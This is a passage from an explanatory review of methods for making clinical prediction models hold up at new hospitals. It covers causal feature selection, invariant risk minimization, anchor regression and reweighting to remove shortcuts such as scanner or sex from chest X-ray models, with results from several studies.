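| Use of health care | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |

The features treated as clear causes of death in hospital were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A model limited to these leaves out the patient's blood pressure, breathing and laboratory results, and few advocates of causal models would propose using it. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the clear causes often did little more than predict the more common outcome, and they failed to transfer well partly because they had learned little in the first place.

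The strict selection also violates the min-max result's requirement that every direct cause of the outcome be included. Obesity is a well-known cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt left it out of the strict set because diabetes treatment can also affect weight. They acknowledge that their caution may have excluded relevant causes. Their rule may also have let in an effect of diabetes, since some people quit smoking because of the diagnosis.

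The wider set is a better test of the causal position, but in several tasks it is almost the same as the full set. It contains 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 42 of the 46 for readmission, so comparing the two sets could hardly show a large difference. The intensive-care tasks are a more informative test because the wider set leaves out four fifths of the features, and models with all features still did at least as well as those with the wider set. However, the evidence against using only features certain to be causes is much stronger than the evidence for adding features that nobody suspects of being causes. If the extra features do help, it may be because of hidden confounders, as Reddy and colleagues argued.

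Few of these tasks resemble moving a model to a new hospital. The domains are racial groups in the diabetes task, weight categories in the hypertension task and types of insurance in the task of predicting death in hospital. In the insurance task, the new domain is patients on Medicare, the American public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. These patients differ from the others in age and health, but a change of insurance doesn't involve a new scanner or record system.

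Nastl and Hardt doubt the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself, so they ask advocates of causal methods to supply real datasets where the methods succeed. One case they suggest examining is a pneumonia mortality model that learned to treat asthma as protective because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care.

In the other, a group trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply after the record system changed in 2008, but it held up surprisingly well when experts had first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that several ways of recording the same quantity counted as one. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. The result fits the third position in this debate at least as well, since the experts corrected for a change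 in measurement, which did not require knowing what causes death.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is a poor measure of a risk model when the outcome is rare. Suppose half of a population has a 5% risk of diabetes and the other half a 20% risk. Since nobody's risk exceeds 50%, the most accurate classifier predicts that nobody has diabetes, and it is right for 87.5% of people. Adding data on which half each person belongs to wouldn't improve that accuracy, but it would raise the model's AUC from 0.5 to 0.67 and help a doctor decide whom to test. A causal model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone may therefore still contain useful information about risk.

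Nastl and Hardt repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it, and reached the same conclusions. This measure gives both groups equal weight, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold for predicting yes, and it doesn't measure calibration.

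That omission matters because causal features might do better on calibration than on accuracy. In the previous section's simulation of cognitive impairment, the model with only direct causes stayed better calibrated in a younger population, despite its lower AUC. The change in accuracy is also hard to interpret. All the diabetes models lost 4 to 5 percentage points in the new racial groups. A model that always predicts "no diabetes" loses one point of accuracy for each point that prevalence rises, so much of this drop may reflect a higher rate of diabetes and not a failure of the relations the models learned.

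### Later tests in intensive care

Cheng, Song and colleagues, who already supported causal models, present a model called cDEEP in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025). It predicts whether a patient will have any of six outcomes within 24 hours, including sepsis, acute kidney injury and death. It uses up to 14 days of records from two large American databases. The team trained it on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on 51,617 patients aged 76 or older. The median age was 59 in the training group and 83 in the test group. In the training group, 4.8% of admissions ended in death, compared with 8.2% in the test group.

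cDEEP selects its own causes during training. The procedure alternates between fitting the network and adjusting, for each input, an estimated probability that it is a direct cause of the outcome. A penalty pushes these probabilities down, so an input survives only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Of 39 variables, between 17 and 27 survived, depending on the condition. For patients up to 75, the model reached an AUC of 0.915 for kidney injury and 0.906 for death, but only 0.688 for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

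In most comparisons on older patients, cDEEP with only the selected variables matched or beat four other methods that used every variable. It did better still after Cheng and colleagues trained it further on all the variables. The conclusions were similar when they split patients by date and trained on those admitted before 2014. Cheng and colleagues took the improvement from adding variables as further support for their method, explaining that the other variables may contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. But Nastl and Hardt's study would also lead one to expect the same model to transfer better when given the remaining features.

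The selected variables are not causes in the sense used here, either. Cheng and colleagues use Granger causality, which counts an input as a cause if changing it changes the model's prediction. They also assume that the conditions being predicted never affect the inputs. But creatinine, one of the variables selected for kidney injury, is an effect of the injury. It builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so doctors use it to make the diagnosis, and it is a very good predictor. cDEEP is better described as a model limited to the most useful predictors, which may be why the restriction hurt its performance less than it hurt that of the models limited to clear causes in Nastl and Hardt's experiments.

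In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal features help large language models predict seven outcomes, such as death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They ran three causal discovery algorithms, five times each, on the records of 16,000 patients from two databases. A feature counted as causal if an algorithm identified it as a direct or indirect cause in at least three runs. They then gave six language models a written description of each patient, with either all the features or only the causal ones.

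The causal features often made the predictions worse. Features from one algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, caused the largest drop, while features from another, GES, consistently improved predictions for three open-weight models. Wang and colleagues also asked the language models to edit GES's lists of causes or write their own. The table shows two models' average AUC across the seven outcomes in the older database.

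| Features | Gemini-2-Pro | Qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.657 | 0.637 |
| GES's causes, edited by the language model | 0.640 | 0.645 |
| Causes named by the language model | 0.656 | 0.652 |

These differences are small, and Qwen3-8b's improvement came with a lower F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of cases found), which fell from 0.52 to 0.47 with either list. Wang and colleagues blame the discovery algorithms' assumptions, especially the assumption that the data include every confounder. They add that features with no causal role can still be strong predictors.

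The study is weak evidence about transfer because both databases come from the same Boston hospital. It is also an unusual test of shortcut learning, because the language models were not trained on the patients' records and answered from general knowledge. Removing a feature therefore could not stop them from learning a misleading correlation in those records, as it could for a model trained on them. A shorter list of features may have helped the smaller model simply by making the description easier to process. All the language models did worse than conventional ones. Their best AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.87, against 0.91 for conventional models, though their developers have since released much stronger versions.

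*CAFE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for causal structure. Its system uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from existing ones, but does not restrict the model to causes. The tests used American census data from the same survey as four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. When the system moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-domain performance. A rival system that built features from correlations did worse out-of-domain than the original features in two of the three shifts.

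*CAFE* also reports that, under artificial shifts, its method's performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competing methods. The researchers had designed those shifts to leave the causal mechanisms unchanged, which is when causal features should do well. The census result is more persuasive because nobody arranged for the mechanisms to stay fixed. It suggests that a causal graph can help even when developers don't use it to discard features, although the tests were not clinical.

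### What a fair test would need

Some researchers think most existing datasets cannot settle the question. In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in-domain are also more accurate out-of-domain, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Many people have taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that would expose a shortcut.

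Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the argument with the first section's example of chest tubes in patients with a collapsed lung. Suppose that in every dataset, half of the patients have a collapsed lung and none of the others have a chest tube. One model examines the lungs and is correct for 80% of patients everywhere. Another diagnoses a collapsed lung whenever it detects a tube. On the training wards, 90% of patients with the condition have a tube, so the second model is correct for 95% of all patients. On another hospital's wards, where 80% of patients with the condition have a tube, it is correct for 90%. A benchmark that used the second hospital's wards as its new domain would rank the tube model first both in-domain and out-of-domain. In an emergency department where only 10% of patients with the condition have a tube, the same model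 would be correct for only 55%.

Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on non-causal features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one of them: the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. The team then examined widely used datasets, including image datasets from the benchmark suites DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for data from before and after a natural upheaval, such as a pandemic. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that suitable datasets exist, because it had already reported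 real data in which higher in-domain performance went with lower out-of-domain performance.

In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the sets of features that gave higher in-domain accuracy generally gave higher out-of-domain accuracy too, which seems to be the pattern Salaudeen and colleagues object to. If so, the tasks can't show whether the models with all features relied on shortcuts. Nastl and Hardt may have added to the problem by keeping the versions of models with the highest in-domain accuracy. Salaudeen's team warns, according to Stanford HAI, that choosing models by tests unlike the intended use can reinforce reliance on shortcuts. But a developer who has no data from the new hospital can't easily choose any other way.

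The objection also has a weakness, because if a dataset counts as a fair test only when a correlation reverses or nearly vanishes, standard training will look bad on every fair test. Such datasets can test whether a method resists shortcuts, but they can't show how often a hospital will need that resistance. Nastl and Hardt asked which features work best under the differences between groups that existing datasets record, and their tasks are reasonable for that question. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a new hospital is more like another ward full of treated patients or more like the emergency department.

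Good average results at a new hospital don't settle this, because a model can do well on average and still fail for one group of patients. If the second hospital in the example tested three ward patients for every emergency patient, the tube model would be correct for 81% of patients. That would be a higher share than for the model based on the lungs, even though the tube model would do far worse in the emergency department.

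In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search out-of-domain data for groups of examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. They found coherent groups of this kind in several standard benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the out-of-domain data. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, reports that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

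This is the most direct evidence that a benchmark can show accuracy on the line and still contain harmful shortcuts. However, the algorithm selects patients because the pattern fails for them, so they would not necessarily form a separate group in a hospital. If a model is worst for three quarters of patients but still does well on average, it must be only slightly worse for those patients or much better for the rest. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how many extra patients such a model would misdiagnose.

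## Does training for stability across hospitals work?

Domain generalization methods, which train a model to do well in domains outside its training data, have rarely beaten standard training on clinical data. Most learn relations that hold across several hospitals. They need each record to be labeled with its hospital or period, but they don't need a causal graph. In four large comparisons between 2020 and 2023, no such method was reliably better than standard training. The main exception is anchor regression, which Londschien and colleagues tested in intensive care, but its gains were small and uneven.

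### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that standard training throws away useful information by ignoring where each record came from. Their example is a model that tells cows from camels in photographs. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another stand on green pasture, pasture predicts cows in both countries. A cow's shape doesn't vary between the countries, but the strength of the relation between pasture and cows does, which suggests that a model shouldn't rely on pasture.

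Their method divides a model into two stages. A function Φ extracts features from the inputs, and a final layer w turns those features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error at hospital e, the method solves

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) at each training hospital separately.

In other words, if every hospital kept Φ and refitted w to its own patients, none of them would need to change it. This condition is hard to impose exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Φ now makes the prediction itself, and the method minimises

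Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(k·Φ)/dk at k = 1 )² ].

The derivative measures how quickly the error at hospital e would change if someone multiplied all the model's outputs there by a number k close to 1. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the error. The developer chooses λ to set how much average accuracy to give up for stability.

A result similar to the min-max theorem links invariance to causes. Suppose shifts can change anything except the average outcome for given direct causes, and can change the outcome's random variation only within limits. Then a predictor is invariant across all possible domains if and only if it uses the direct causes and nothing else. But a developer can check invariance only across the hospitals in the training data.

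The earlier worked example shows how this can go wrong. In it, a cause C affects severity Y, and severity affects a marker M with a strength a that depends on hospital policy. Suppose a developer has unlimited data from two hospitals, with a = 1 and a = 0.5. The best weights for C and M are 0.5 and 0.5 at the first hospital, but 0.8 and 0.4 at the second, so a model that uses both inputs freely breaks the condition. C alone satisfies it, with a best weight of 1 at both hospitals, but so does M alone, with a best weight of 2/3 at both. The mean squared errors for M alone are 0.67 at the first hospital and 1.33 at the second, which average 1, the same as for C alone.

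Invariant risk minimization therefore does not favor the cause over the marker. At a hospital with a = −1, the model that uses M alone would have an error of 6, compared with 1 for C and 2.9 for standard training on the same two hospitals. Adding a third training hospital with a = 0 would rule out the marker, because its best weight there is zero. This agrees with a theorem Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models. A model that combines d inputs into r features needs at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains, which is three here.

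### How many hospitals the method needs

That number grows with the number of inputs, so it would be enormous for images. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives a less demanding condition for yes-or-no outcomes. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of stable features, which have the same relation to the outcome in every domain, and unstable features, whose relation to the outcome varies. Under that assumption, the method finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than unstable features.

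With fewer training hospitals, the best solution to the method's objective uses unstable features. It meets the invariance condition at every training hospital and has a lower error there than the truly invariant predictor, so the developer could not detect the problem from the training data. If scanners, record systems and local habits produced 50 unstable features, a developer would need at least 51 training hospitals.

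The result for nonlinear models, including neural networks, is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features for patients who resemble those in the training data and behaves like a model with standard training for everyone else. Its penalty is almost zero because nearly all training patients are in the first group. At a sufficiently different hospital, nearly all patients are in the second group, so the predictor loses its protection against unstable correlations. If those correlations reverse there, almost every prediction can be wrong. The same problem affects several later methods, such as one that penalises differences in error between domains.

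This proof shows that such a predictor exists and would score well, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Experiments are needed to determine how well the methods work in practice.

### Null results on images and patient records

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), by two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, was the first large comparison. It tested invariant risk minimization, standard training and seven other methods on seven image datasets, none of them medical. The study held out each domain in turn, gave every method the same amount of tuning, and trained 45,900 networks. Average accuracy in the held-out domains was 67.0% for standard training and 66.0% for invariant risk minimization. The best method, CORAL, which makes the extracted features have the same means and correlations in every domain, reached 67.2%.

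Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that results depended heavily on how researchers chose a method's settings. One of their datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to demonstrate their method, invariant risk minimization. The colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of the images in two domains but in only 10% in the third, while the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the training domains, invariant risk minimization averaged 51.8% accuracy and standard training 52.0%. When they used data from the held-out domain instead, the averages were 70.2% and 58.5%. So the method can work, but here it needed labelled data from the domain where the model would be used.

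*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared standard training with seven other methods on medical data. In one task, models learned to predict death in intensive care using data from three regions of the United States and were then tested on data from the South. The model with standard training had an AUC of 0.879 there, slightly above the 0.852 of a model trained on the South's own data. Since standard training showed no drop in performance, the other methods had nothing to correct, and strong invariance penalties made the predictions worse.

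In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a Spanish one. For eight diagnoses together, none of the other methods beat standard training, which had an AUC of 0.862. The best of them had 0.857, and a network trained on the Spanish images had 0.894. For pneumonia alone, CORAL did better than standard training (0.756 against 0.718), but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of standard training (0.053).

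Zhang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in the intensive-care data by adding an input that matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, but for only 10% in the South. With standard training the AUC fell to 0.305, far worse than guessing, and the best of the other methods reached only 0.400. Results improved much more when they chose the models using a separate group of hospitals where the planted input carried no information. Standard training then reached 0.678 and invariant risk minimization 0.733.

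In another test, they selected patients so that death was much more common among men in the training regions and among women in the South. With sex as an input, standard training had an AUC of 0.652, and none of the methods scored above 0.657. Removing sex from the inputs raised the AUC of standard training to 0.766. A developer who knew which input was the shortcut could therefore gain far more by deleting it than by using any of these methods.

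*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) studied changes over time at one Boston hospital, using intensive-care records to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. A sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 had an AUC 0.090 lower for patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 new patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, this meant about one more missed case.

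Guo and colleagues then trained models on all the data from 2008 to 2016, treating each three-year period as a domain. On the 2017–2019 patients, some of the methods did slightly better than standard training and others slightly worse, with no difference in AUC above 0.05. The penalties selected by tuning were usually so weak that they hardly affected training, but stronger ones didn't help either. Adding the more recent years to standard training raised the AUC by up to 0.049.

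*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) illustrates the practical consequences of performance loss over time with a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic. The model was built on data from 2013 to 2015. At Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, it performed below expectations and produced many false alarms.

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the four comparisons, covering 334,812 intensive-care stays in four databases, from Amsterdam, Switzerland, Boston and a group of 208 American hospitals. Its models predicted death, sepsis and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In this comparison, performance fell enough at new hospitals to leave room for improvement. For example, the AUC of a kidney-injury model trained in Amsterdam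 dropped by 0.21 when the model was tested on the group of 208 hospitals.

The table gives the AUC for kidney injury for models trained on three of the databases and tested on the fourth. V-REx penalises differences in error between domains, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors.

| Method | Amsterdam | Switzerland | American group | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
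| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| V-REx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

V-REx had the largest gain in the study, on the Swiss database, but it did much worse than standard training on the other three databases. A developer could not have known in advance which result to expect. Of the five methods, only GroupDRO was never significantly worse than standard training across the 12 combinations of task and database, and it was significantly better in two.

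Pooling the databases with standard training usually did about as well as training on whichever single database transferred best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would need to recalibrate them. Rockenschaub and colleagues also warn against judging transfer by the change in AUC alone. A sepsis model from the American group had a higher AUC in Boston (0.769) than on that group's own data (0.749), but it still did worse in Boston than a model trained there (0.824).

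These null results have several possible explanations. In some datasets, models trained the standard way performed no worse in the new domain, so there was no loss to prevent. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with 208 hospitals in the data, almost every test hospital resembles some training hospital. Three training databases, on the other hand, may be too few to reveal which relations are stable. Three domains could expose at most two unstable features under Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition. Nastl and Hardt's tests of causally motivated methods also had few training domains and showed no benefit.

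The methods may also impose the wrong kind of stability. CORAL, for instance, requires the extracted features to look the same at every hospital, which is a mistake if one hospital's patients really are sicker. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that tries three kinds of invariance and gives the most weight to the one that the data can satisfy without losing predictive information. The motivating example is a clinic whose records mix symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs, each with a different causal relation to the disease. In tests on simulated data and ordinary image benchmarks, the method beat those with one fixed invariance, but its value for patient records is unknown.

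### What anchor regression penalises

Anchor regression requires less than full invariance. It allows a model to use unstable relations but penalises it if its predictions are too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others. For a linear model with coefficients b, Londschien and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ].

The inner sum runs over the nₑ patients at hospital e. A patient's residual is the outcome minus the prediction, and r̄ₑ is the mean residual at that hospital. With γ = 1, the second term disappears and the method is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the mean residual at every training hospital moves towards zero. In theory, the fitted model has the smallest worst-case error over new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals but to a greater extent, which γ determines.

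The earlier example of vasopressors shows what the penalty guards against. These drugs should raise blood pressure at every hospital, but their association with death depends on prescribing policy. Suppose that at two hospitals of equal size, 20% of patients are severely ill and have a 50% risk of death, while the rest have a 5% risk. The records omit severity, and the drug has no effect on survival. The first hospital gives the drug to every severely ill patient and no one else. The second also gives it to a quarter of the other patients, so 40% of its patients receive it.

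Ordinary regression on the pooled data predicts a 5% risk of death without the drug and 35% with it. The overall death rate is 14% at both hospitals, but the model predicts an average of 11% at the first and 17% at the second. Anchor regression penalises these two errors, and it can reduce them only by giving the drug less weight. The last column below shows the results at a third hospital, which has the same kinds of patients but gives the drug to 60% of them.

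| γ | Extra predicted risk for patients on the drug | Overestimate of average risk at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 30 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 26 points | 8 points |
| 22 | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 0 points |

The protection makes predictions less accurate for patients on the drug at the first hospital. Their risk of death is 50%, but the predicted risk falls from 35% to 24.5% as γ rises from 1 to 22. With unlimited γ, the model predicts 14% for everyone and doesn't distinguish the severely ill from the rest.

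Suppose instead that both hospitals give the drug only to severely ill patients, and the second uses it more because 40% of its patients are severely ill. Its death rate is then 23%, and a model that adds 45 percentage points to the predicted risk of death for patients on the drug is right on average at both hospitals. Nothing is penalised, so the drug keeps its full weight. So the method can distinguish a hospital with sicker patients from one that prescribes more freely, even without a record of severity, as long as the difference shows up in the hospitals' average outcomes.

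Anchor regression cannot detect a relation that changes between hospitals without affecting the averages. In the example with C and M, every variable has a mean of zero at every hospital, so the mean residual at each hospital is zero whatever weights the model uses. It would therefore give the same answer as standard training for any γ, and would fail in the same way where a = −1.

Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the remaining errors of the trees before it. The algorithm fits each new tree to the slope of the penalised loss, then sets the values at the ends of its branches to minimise that loss. The guarantee for linear models does not extend to trees, but trees predict a constant value beyond the range of the training data, which prevents extreme predictions for unusual patients.

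### Gains by database and task

The nine databases contain 10 million observations. The team tested models on each of six core databases after training them on the other five. Two of the six come from the same Boston hospital in different periods, so testing on either is partly a test of change over time. The team kept three very dissimilar databases out of training altogether: a Chicago network with sparser records, a children's hospital in Zhejiang, and a hospital in Zigong whose database includes only patients with suspected infections.

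The table lists the targets for which Londschien and colleagues report a gain over the same kind of model without the penalty. For kidney injury and circulatory failure, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of a model's alarms that are correct as it detects more of the true cases.

| Prediction | Model | Targets with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in 24 hours | Trees | Zhejiang (error about 3% lower); American group, Switzerland, Boston 2001–2008 and Chicago (about 1%) |
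| Creatinine in 24 hours | Linear | Salzburg, Zigong and Zhejiang (1–3%); American group and Boston 2001–2008 (less) |
| Kidney injury within 48 hours | Trees | Zhejiang (about 4%); some others (about 1%) |
| Lactate in 4 hours | Linear | Salzburg, Chicago and Zhejiang |
| Circulatory failure within 8 hours | Trees | Some targets, often the very dissimilar ones |

For creatinine, neither trees nor linear models had a comparable gain in Amsterdam or the later Boston data. Trees also had none in Salzburg or Zigong, and linear models had none in Switzerland or Chicago. For lactate, the results for trees were similar to those for linear models but noisier.

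Small reductions in error, such as 1%, produced the doubling, mentioned earlier, in the number of local patients that outside data could replace. For creatinine, this doubling occurred with trees tested on the earlier Boston records, and with linear models tested on the American group, Salzburg and Zigong. Zhejiang had the largest percentage gain, but even the improved model there could replace fewer than 100 local patients.

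These figures show what was possible with a good choice of γ. When the team chose γ by holding out each training database in turn, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which they consider too small for the very dissimilar hospitals. In the vasopressor example, a γ of 4 removes only about an eighth of the overestimate. A large γ could help most at a hospital unlike any in the training data, but the model's developers have no good way to choose γ for such a hospital.

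### When to use outside data, local data or both

Londschien and colleagues found that the best use of outside data depends on how many patients a hospital has recorded itself. They describe three regimes:

1. **Use only outside data.** With very few local patients, any attempt to adjust the model to them adds more noise than information.
2. **Refit the outside model.** With more local patients, a developer should start from the outside model and adjust it. A linear model's coefficients can move towards values that suit the local patients, but a penalty keeps them near the original ones. A boosted model keeps the structure of its trees and changes only the predicted values.
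3. **Use only local data.** With enough local patients, a model trained from scratch does best and the outside data add nothing.

For five of the six core databases, the third regime starts at the 10,000 to 50,000 local patients mentioned earlier. The researchers extrapolated some of these numbers from smaller samples because not every database had enough patients to reach that regime. Refitting begins to help with fewer patients, though the number varies by task and database.

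Many hospitals would spend years in the second regime. The Amsterdam database, for example, has 8,946 patients with usable creatinine data from 2003 to 2016. Dissimilar hospitals leave that regime much sooner.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compared a European university hospital with the Boston database and found that outside data or models helped only when local data were scarce or unavailable. Simpler models also transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns.

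Whether invariance improves performance at unseen hospitals matters most in the first regime, where a hospital has no outcome data of its own. A hospital can leave that regime by collecting outcomes for a modest number of patients. Londschien and colleagues describe performance without local data as rather poor and recommend refitting where possible.

### How far this supports a causal claim

Anchor regression is related to instrumental-variable regression, a method for estimating causal effects that requires a variable that affects the outcome only by changing an input. The hospital is such a variable in the vasopressor example, because the two hospitals differ only in their prescribing. With unlimited γ, anchor regression therefore recovers the drug's true effect on survival, which is zero. Real hospitals also differ in their staff, equipment and patients, all of which can affect survival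 directly. Anchor regression allows for these differences, but it can then no longer identify causes. In the example, the drug's weight at γ = 22 is 15 points. This is neither the drug's effect nor the association at either hospital, so a developer would be wrong to read it as the harm done by vasopressors.

The method still offers robustness, and the results partly fit the theory behind it. The gains tended to be largest at the hospitals that differed most from the training data, as the theory predicts. They were often largest in Zhejiang, where the average creatinine level was far below that of any other database, and the penalty addresses differences in averages. The improvement for kidney injury in Zhejiang can't come just from shifting every prediction up or down, because the precision-recall curve depends only on how the model ranks patients.

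Other results make a causal explanation less convincing. The theory requires that nothing else in the system affect the variable that defines the groups, which is true of a hospital's identity. Londschien and colleagues also tried grouping patients by diagnosis codes. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the illness and its treatment. The penalty still helped, which they take as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions. But if the method works about as well when a central causal assumption is false, the reason for the gains may not be causal.

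Ordinary regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients to prevent overfitting, may explain part of the result. When the team made this shrinkage ten times stronger in linear models, the best γ became about ten times smaller. They don't know why, but this suggests that the two penalties have partly the same effect. The experiments compared anchor models only with the same models at γ = 1, so they can't show whether a penalty with no causal motivation would have done as well.

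## Can a known shortcut be removed from medical images?

A developer who can name a shortcut can often reduce a model's reliance on it, provided the training data include some images in which the shortcut would lead to the wrong prediction. Naming the shortcut matters because an imaging model's inputs are pixels. No single pixel causes pneumonia or results from it, so an expert can't sort the inputs into causes and effects the way Nastl and Hardt sorted survey answers. Cropping can't remove a scanner's noise or the signs of a patient's sex either, because they run through the whole image.

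A developer can instead record the suspected shortcut as a second label on each training image, then train the network to make predictions that don't depend on it. Hospital records often show which scanner took an X-ray, so the developer can supply this label even if nobody can see the scanner's effect on the image. Once trained, the model requires only the image as input.

### A causal graph with two labels

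Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, begin with a causal graph. Y is the disease, V is the nuisance label, such as the scanner, and X is the image. X* is the part of the image's content through which the disease shows:

- Y → X* → X ← V
- Y ↔ V

The double arrow means that disease and scanner are correlated because they share an unrecorded cause, such as the hospital, although neither affects the other. Nobody observes X* directly, but the method assumes that it could be computed from the pixels.

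The aim is a model whose error stays the same when the correlation between Y and V changes, as long as the disease remains equally common. A model that used only X* would achieve this, because the disease affects X* in the same way whichever scanner the hospital uses. Makar and colleagues prove that if Y and V were independent, such a model would also be the most accurate possible. They therefore adjust the training data to imitate a population in which Y and V are independent.

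### Weights that break the correlation

The adjustment gives each image a weight that depends on its two labels:

u(y, v) = P(Y = y) · P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

The top of the fraction is the share of images that would have this pair of labels if disease and scanner were independent, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show pneumonia and 400 come from an old scanner:

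| Group | X-rays | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, old scanner | 160 | 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.16 = 0.5 | 80 |
| Pneumonia, new scanner | 40 | 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.04 = 3 | 120 |
| No pneumonia, old scanner | 240 | 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 1.33 | 320 |
| No pneumonia, new scanner | 560 | 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.56 = 0.86 | 480 |

Before weighting, 40% of the old scanner's X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 6.7% of the new scanner's. After weighting, the rate is 20% for both, so recognising the scanner no longer helps a network predict pneumonia.

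Weighting can't make up for a group with no images, so the method would not work on DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset, where source and diagnosis coincided completely. A small group causes a milder problem, because the 40 X-rays in the second row are weighted to count as 120 and anything unusual about them gets three times the weight.

### A penalty on what the network extracts

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, its representation φ(X), and a final layer h converts these numbers into a prediction. In the weighted data pneumonia is equally common on both scanners, so a representation that captured only the disease would have the same distribution for both. Makar and colleagues penalise any difference, which they measure with the maximum mean discrepancy:

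MMD = max over ω of [ average of ω(φ(X)) when V = 0 − average of ω(φ(X)) when V = 1 ]

Here ω can be any function from a large class, and the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The network then minimises

Σᵢ uᵢ · loss( h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + α · MMD²

where the weights also enter the averages in the second term, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the weights, even a perfect pneumonia detector would incur the penalty. It would flag 40% of the old scanner's images and 6.7% of the new scanner's, so its representation would differ between the two scanners. A strong penalty would force the network to discard some of what it had learned about pneumonia.

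With unlimited data, the weights would be enough without the penalty. With limited data, the network tends to fit the peculiarities of the few images with large weights. The penalty excludes many of these bad solutions but not the right one, which already satisfies it. Makar and colleagues show that, for linear models, the penalty limits how far a model can rely on the average difference between images with V = 0 and V = 1. They expect it to help most when V changes the image conspicuously. In a test on photographs of birds against land or water, the penalty improved performance even when background and species were uncorrelated in training.

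### A test with sex as the shortcut

For a test on medical images, the team used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, with pneumonia as the outcome and sex as the shortcut. They left out most women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. They tested the networks on data with this same correlation and on data with no correlation between sex and pneumonia.

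| Training method | AUC, same correlation | AUC, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
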